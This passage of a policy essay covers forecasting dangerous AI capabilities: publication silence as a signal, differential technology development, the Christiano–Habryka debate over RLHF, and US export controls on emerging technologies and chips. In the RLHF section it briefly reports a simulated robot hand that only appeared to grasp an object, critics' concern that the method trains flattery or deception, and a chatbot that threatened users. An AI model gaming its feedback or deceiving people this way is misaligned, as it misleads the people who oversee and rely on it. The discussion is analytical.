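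Chip purchases are harder to hide, and governments that control chip exports already collect some records of them. These records indicate how large a model a company could train, but not what it has discovered. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's reasoning training at about $294,000, excluding the model it started from. That is too small to pick out of a company's total spending on computing. Training the starting model took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the general reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order on AI.

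Reporting laws can give governments information that companies would never publish. A California law signed in September 2025, SB 53, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This gives the state some information about models that companies never release. However, a summary of risks need not describe the developer's methods, and it can cover only the dangers the developer thought to assess. To be useful for forecasting, a reporting law would also have to cover major new training methods and strictly limit who could read the reports. A confidential report on o1's method in late 2023 could have given a government more than a year's head start over anyone relying on published papers.

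### Whether silence can still be a signal

Flerov's reasoning depends on how unusual silence is. The odds that a secret advance exists should change by the ratio

P(silence if there is a secret advance) / P(silence if there is not)

Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a secret advance. With invented but plausible figures, the same silence means very different things in the two periods:

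| | Fission research in the early 1940s | An AI company today |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of silence if there is a secret advance | 90% | 95% |
| Chance of silence if there is not | 2% | 80% |
| Ratio | 45 | 1.2 |
| Probability of a secret advance after noticing the silence | 83% | 12% |

OpenAI had already declined in March 2023 to describe how it built GPT-4, so its silence about reasoning in 2024 was unremarkable. An embargo like Google DeepMind's makes silence an even weaker signal, because a gap of less than six months may mean only that a paper is waiting to be published. Patent applications don't make up for the missing papers, since they usually stay secret for 18 months.

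A break in one group's publishing habits is more informative. If a team averages ten papers a year on a subject, published at random times, the chance of none in six months is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 per cent. But among 1,000 such teams, we would still expect about seven to publish nothing in that period by chance, and many more to stop because people changed jobs or lost interest. Silence would be stronger evidence of withheld work if several leading teams stopped writing about the same subject at about the same time, stayed with their employers, and kept publishing on other things. An analyst could then ask the companies or look for changes in hiring.

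Rivals can run the same check. A government that suddenly stopped publication on one dangerous method would risk showing everyone where to look, as American physicists showed Flerov when they stopped publishing on fission. The government would attract less attention if researchers kept publishing harmless work on the same subject, although each of those papers might also reveal something useful.

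## Acting on a forecast: human-feedback training and a US export-control law

The physicists who withheld papers on fission in 1940 wanted to slow another country's path to a bomb. Differential technology development broadens this idea to include speeding up protective research as well as delaying dangerous research. Sandbrink et al., who now call it risk-sensitive innovation, say it requires someone to foresee what a technology will do and someone to be able to change when it arrives. They think both are sometimes possible. An earlier version of their paper presents the approach as a way to generate options that governments should then examine more broadly.

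The idea of acting on a forecast has had two partial trials in AI. Researchers sped up the development of human-feedback training, a method meant partly to make AI safer, and it became a main ingredient of ChatGPT. In an export-control law, Congress ordered the US government to identify important technologies early, and the government ended up controlling mainly computer chips.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

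Clean energy is the leading example for Sandbrink et al. Governments and companies paid for solar panels long before these could compete with coal. Sandberg notes that the price of a panel falls about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped doubles, so after five doublings it costs about a third as much. Sandberg groups risk-reducing technologies by how they work:

| Kind | How it reduces a risk | Example |
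|---|---|---|
| Safety | Changes the risky technology itself | Coded locks on nuclear weapons |
| Defensive | Protects people without changing the risky technology | Seat belts and airbags |
| Substitute | Does the same job with less risk | Solar power instead of coal |

Safety technologies often do little if they come late. The US began adding coded locks to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but the armed forces resented them, took years to install them properly, and may have set the codes to all zeros.

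Delaying a technology is usually harder than speeding one up. Sandberg compared bans on subjects from margarine to human cloning and found that none had been watertight, though some had worked much better than others:

| Bans tend to work when | Bans tend to fail when |
|---|---|
| The technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities | People can develop it cheaply in places that are hard to monitor |
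| Few people want it | Many people have strong reasons to want it |
| One body decides and enforces | Many regulators, developers and customers are involved |

The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons has largely held, and few armies seem to want such weapons. The US tried to limit exports of strong encryption in the 1990s and mostly failed, because code is easy to copy across borders. A new machine-learning method is much more like encryption than like a laser weapon.

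Delay also requires everyone to cooperate. If *n* groups decide independently, and each has a probability *p* of going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 20 laboratories each have a 5 per cent chance of publishing a dangerous method by mistake, the chance that at least one publishes it is 64 per cent. Protective research benefits from the same effect. If 20 funders each have a 5 per cent chance of supporting a neglected defence, the chance that at least one funds it is also 64 per cent.

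All of this assumes the funder can tell which technologies are protective, but many have too many effects for anyone to label them good or bad. In the invented network, the long-input method led to both a contract reader and an unaided break-in. The whole-project reader could also have helped programmers repair flaws before anyone exploited them. To judge the long-input method, a funder would have to add up the value of everything downstream, including uses nobody has thought of. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the resulting timing problem. Early on, people don't know enough about a technology's harms to control it well, and by the time they do, businesses and users who depend on it will resist controls.

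Sandberg largely accepts this objection for general-purpose technologies, and expects the approach to work best when a protective technology directly addresses a specific danger. People also tend to agree more about what makes a technology safer than about whether it is good overall. Sandberg considers the approach very clear for AI: methods for making powerful systems safe should arrive before the systems do. Training on human feedback is a good test of this approach because some of its developers were trying to develop safety methods first.

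### Training on human feedback

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a formula that rewards success. This works for a game with a score but not for a task like cleaning a table, where a simple formula may reward the wrong behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with human judgement:

1. The system attempts a task, and a person watches two clips of one or two seconds each and picks the better one.

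2. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each clip a total reward, *R*₁ or *R*₂, and estimates the chance that the person prefers the first clip as e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂). If the totals are 2 and 1, the chance is 73 per cent.

3. The system practises to increase its predicted reward, and people compare clips of its new behaviour.

The people needed to judge less than 1 per cent of the system's behaviour, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The paper's two reasons for the work are that better communication of human goals would help with the worry that powerful systems might pursue the wrong ones, and would let people use machine learning for many more tasks. A careful reader in 2017 could therefore have expected the method to have commercial uses.

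OpenAI researchers tried the method on LSTM language models that summer, but the results did not look promising enough to continue with that design. They later tried the method again with transformers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how they used it to improve GPT-3 without changing the model's architecture. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT, trained in much the same way, was released in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January.

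### Whether the work did more good than harm

Christiano defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in early 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, mainly arguing that researchers need to solve the simple version of a problem before they can study harder ones. Several more ambitious safety proposals, including one in which AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also depend on learning from costly human judgements. Christiano also argued that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became profitable, and that holding it back might only have hidden how capable the models were, leading to a more sudden jump later.

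Oliver Habryka, who runs the website where the essay appeared, disagreed. Habryka argued that human feedback was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft that added roughly $10 billion of investment in AI. Habryka also doubted that the method was inevitable, arguing that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT and that the only other laboratory to have set up such training, Anthropic, employed many of the same people.

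Much of the disagreement is about whether another training method would have worked about as well as human feedback. Christiano thought that a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have been about as successful. In his view, people were mainly impressed by a free and convenient way to talk to a model that was already much better than GPT-3. Direct comparisons between an OpenAI model trained on highly rated answers and one trained with reinforcement learning had shown real but modest differences.

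Weeks later, Microsoft released a chatbot that insulted and threatened some of its users. Habryka took the behavior as evidence that imitation was not an adequate substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Microsoft had apparently not used that method, though this was an outsider's guess. Christiano replied that the chatbot also repeated itself in ways that well-trained imitation models did not, so Microsoft may just have trained it badly.

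The two also tried to estimate how much ChatGPT had hastened artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people:

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of releasing ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks sooner | 8 to 16 weeks sooner |
| Share due to human feedback | Small | At least half |

By Habryka's figures, human feedback brought such AI at least four to eight weeks closer. The figures in the table are guesses by two informed people, and neither put a comparable number on the safety benefits, so we can't tell from the table whether the work was worthwhile.

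Another commenter thought Christiano's defence undermined itself. If companies would have developed the method anyway, the safety researchers had achieved nothing; otherwise, they were responsible for the commercial boom. Christiano answered that doing something sooner can matter a lot even if it is inevitable. That is fair, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. Christiano also conceded that most of the follow-up safety research had not worked well on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models, so researchers might have lost little by waiting.

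Other critics think the method makes AI less safe. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* collects their arguments, including that the method trains a model to produce whatever people approve of, which may be flattery or deception. In the 2017 work, a simulated robot hand learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Christiano responds that researchers can still train models without human feedback if they want to study what the feedback hides, and that the method makes realistic examples of such failures easier to produce.

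Training on human feedback probably made chatbots commercially useful sooner. Other researchers would likely have developed the method anyway, since Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of earlier work on learning from human ratings and describe their main contribution as making it work on much harder tasks. We can't tell from this whether the net effect was good.

A dependency graph would not have helped with that judgement. It could correctly include an arrow from the 2017 paper to the training of GPT-3, and another from there to ChatGPT. Christiano and Habryka could both accept every arrow, because they disagree about what would have happened otherwise and how much the safety benefits are worth. A funder who had seen the whole graph in 2017 would have known that the method would lead to a popular product five years later, but would still have had to decide whether to fund the research.

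### The search for emerging technologies

The Export Control Reform Act of August 2018 gave the US government a task much like forecasting which machine-learning advances will unlock dangerous capabilities. Section 1758 requires a continuing process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, so that the Department of Commerce can restrict their export. Officials must consider how far other countries have developed each technology, whether controls would slow American research, and whether they would keep the technology from spreading. Under the Act, an expert committee also had to identify technologies that might be developed over the next five or ten years.

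That November the department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published a list of candidate technologies and asked for comments. The list, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), has 14 categories, from biotechnology to hypersonic flight. Its AI category has 11 entries, including neural networks, reinforcement learning, expert systems, computer vision, natural language processing and AI chips.

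Several of these turned out to be very important, but the list covers nearly all of AI, so it would have been hard to miss them. Like the patent maps that show each field as a single point, the list is too coarse. A licence requirement for all neural networks would have affected almost every AI company, and the list gives no basis for singling out one kind of network. The example under natural language processing is machine translation. The transformer, a translation method that would matter far more than most of the list, had already been public for 17 months.

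Few controls followed. Rafaelof (2021), in *Unfinished Business*, a staff report for a commission that advises Congress on China, traced what had happened to the list:

| Date | What the department did |
|---|---|
| November 2018 | Published the candidates, and received 246 comments |
| January 2020 | Put a temporary control on software that uses neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images |
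| May 2020 | Held the first meeting of the expert committee under its new instructions |
| June 2020 | Controlled 24 items related to chemical and biological weapons |
| August 2020 | Asked how to define and identify "foundational" technologies, and received 54 comments |

The department never confirmed that the control on image software came from the new process, and the 24 items did not seem to come from the 2018 categories. The committee that was supposed to look as far as ten years ahead did not meet until 21 months after the Act. Rafaelof concluded that the department had "failed to carry out its responsibilities".

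The missing list also affected foreign investment, because investors must notify the government about certain deals involving listed technologies. American AI start-ups received just over $17 billion from abroad in 2019 and 2020, and Rafaelof thought a clear definition would probably have triggered a review of some of those deals. Investors were also wary of companies whose products might be restricted later.

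Part of the difficulty was that the Act gives no guidance on how an emerging technology differs from a foundational one, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies*. In May 2022 the department stopped trying to separate the two and proposed controls on four marine toxins, according to Torres Trade Law's *BIS's New Approach to Identifying "Emerging and Foundational Technologies"* (2022). That August it added controls on gallium oxide and diamond, which are materials for chips that work at high voltages and temperatures, as the National Law Review's *BIS Issues Rule Export Controls Semiconductor and Gas Turbine Technologies* describes. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* reports that the whole process led to controls on "a few technologies".

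These controls cover specific materials and products with fairly clear military uses. None required anyone to predict which AI research would lead to a dangerous capability.

### From methods to chips

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The aim, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Export Controls* (2025), was to limit China's access to chips that could help it develop AI-powered military systems.

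Chips meet Sandberg's conditions for a workable ban much better than algorithms do. Chips are physical objects, and the best ones are made in enormous factories. GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* adds that production depends, in some cases for a single step, on a few suppliers, including some in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The US therefore needed a handful of governments to cooperate. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security created a category for technology controls that several partner countries had also adopted.

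Controlling chips also requires much less foresight. Computing power was an input to every step from the transformer to models that find software flaws, so an official could restrict it without knowing which method would matter. But the same chip can run a translation service or a weapons program, so the controls also hold back harmless work. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, and companies can rent chips in another country instead of importing them.

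Even a perfect dependency network would have been difficult to use under the 2018 Act. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technologies*, published technology and the results of fundamental research need no export authorisation. A network built from papers therefore contains mostly work that the law doesn't control, and it omits the secret company methods that the law can control. Even if a forecaster had identified the transformer in June 2017, the department could not have restricted the published method.

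The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has an *Emerging Technology Division*, which says it uses intelligence and trade data to assess a technology's maturity, supply chain and availability abroad. These data help track goods but give little indication of which research a future capability will need.

Research funding may be a better place to use a dependency network, because a funder can act before anyone has done the work. Pedraza Fariña (2025) suggests that funders use the information in scientific networks when they weigh a project's possible harms and benefits. The suggestion responds to a proposal by Lee, another legal scholar, to include such harms in the "broader impacts" test that reviewers apply to grant applications. The test would draw on the knowledge of thousands of scientists and engineers rather than relying on a central office. It would come years earlier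 than an export licence, but it would not cover research that companies pay for themselves.

### Maps in the wrong hands

A map good enough to warn a government would also help someone who wants the capability. Working backwards from an unaided break-in produces a list of the components it requires. That person could use an unmapped prerequisite to decide what to work on next, and a list of substitutes to get round a restriction. Researchers built the prerequisite graphs of 2026 to speed up science, so these graphs were already steps in this direction.

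Publishing such a map helps both sides, so its effect depends on who can use it faster. Suppose that without a map, attackers would achieve the break-in at the start of year 6, while defenders would begin repairing software in year 4 and need three years. A map could let the defenders begin a year earlier, but it might also save the attackers a year:

| Who has the map | Break-in possible | Repairs begin | Repairs finished | Time exposed |
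|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Year 6 | Year 4 | Year 7 | 1 year |
| Everyone | Year 5 | Year 3 | Year 6 | 1 year |
| Enough defenders | Year 6 | Year 3 | Year 6 | None |
| Too few defenders, who need four years | Year 6 | Year 3 | Year 7 | 1 year |

In this example, publishing the map achieves nothing. Sharing it privately helps only if the group is large enough to make the repairs and small enough to keep the map secret. Anthropic similarly limited early access to Claude Mythos Preview.

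Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. If a confidential map wrongly marks a harmless method as dangerous, researchers may lose their funding without learning why, and outsiders cannot point out the error. This problem is serious because the existing methods produce many false alarms and nobody has yet tested one on dangerous capabilities. Officials might also trust a secret map too much because nobody has been able to criticise it.

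The amount of detail matters as well. Rafaelof compares the 2018 list with the industrial priorities China announced in 2015, and the two overlap in biotechnology, robotics, new materials and other fields. A rival government could learn very little from a list this broad. A list of the three advances still needed to build a particular weapon would be far more useful, both to officials who need a warning and to anyone trying to build the weapon.

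It would make sense to publish some parts of a map and restrict others. Restricting a general graph of AI research would achieve little, because one of the 2026 graphs was cheap enough that any well-funded group could build its own. Researchers could publish the graph, the forecasting method and its results on harmless capabilities, so that outsiders can measure how often the method is wrong. The government could restrict the results for dangerous capabilities, especially missing steps and substitutes, to people who can build defences and to a few independent reviewers.

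The 2018 Act contains a partial model for this. It requires public comment on the process of identifying technologies, and it provides that at least half of the expert committee should have clearance to see classified information. But other groups will probably produce maps similar to a restricted one. If ten groups could each do so, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of publishing its map within a year, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one did. Defenders with early access should therefore start repairs at once.
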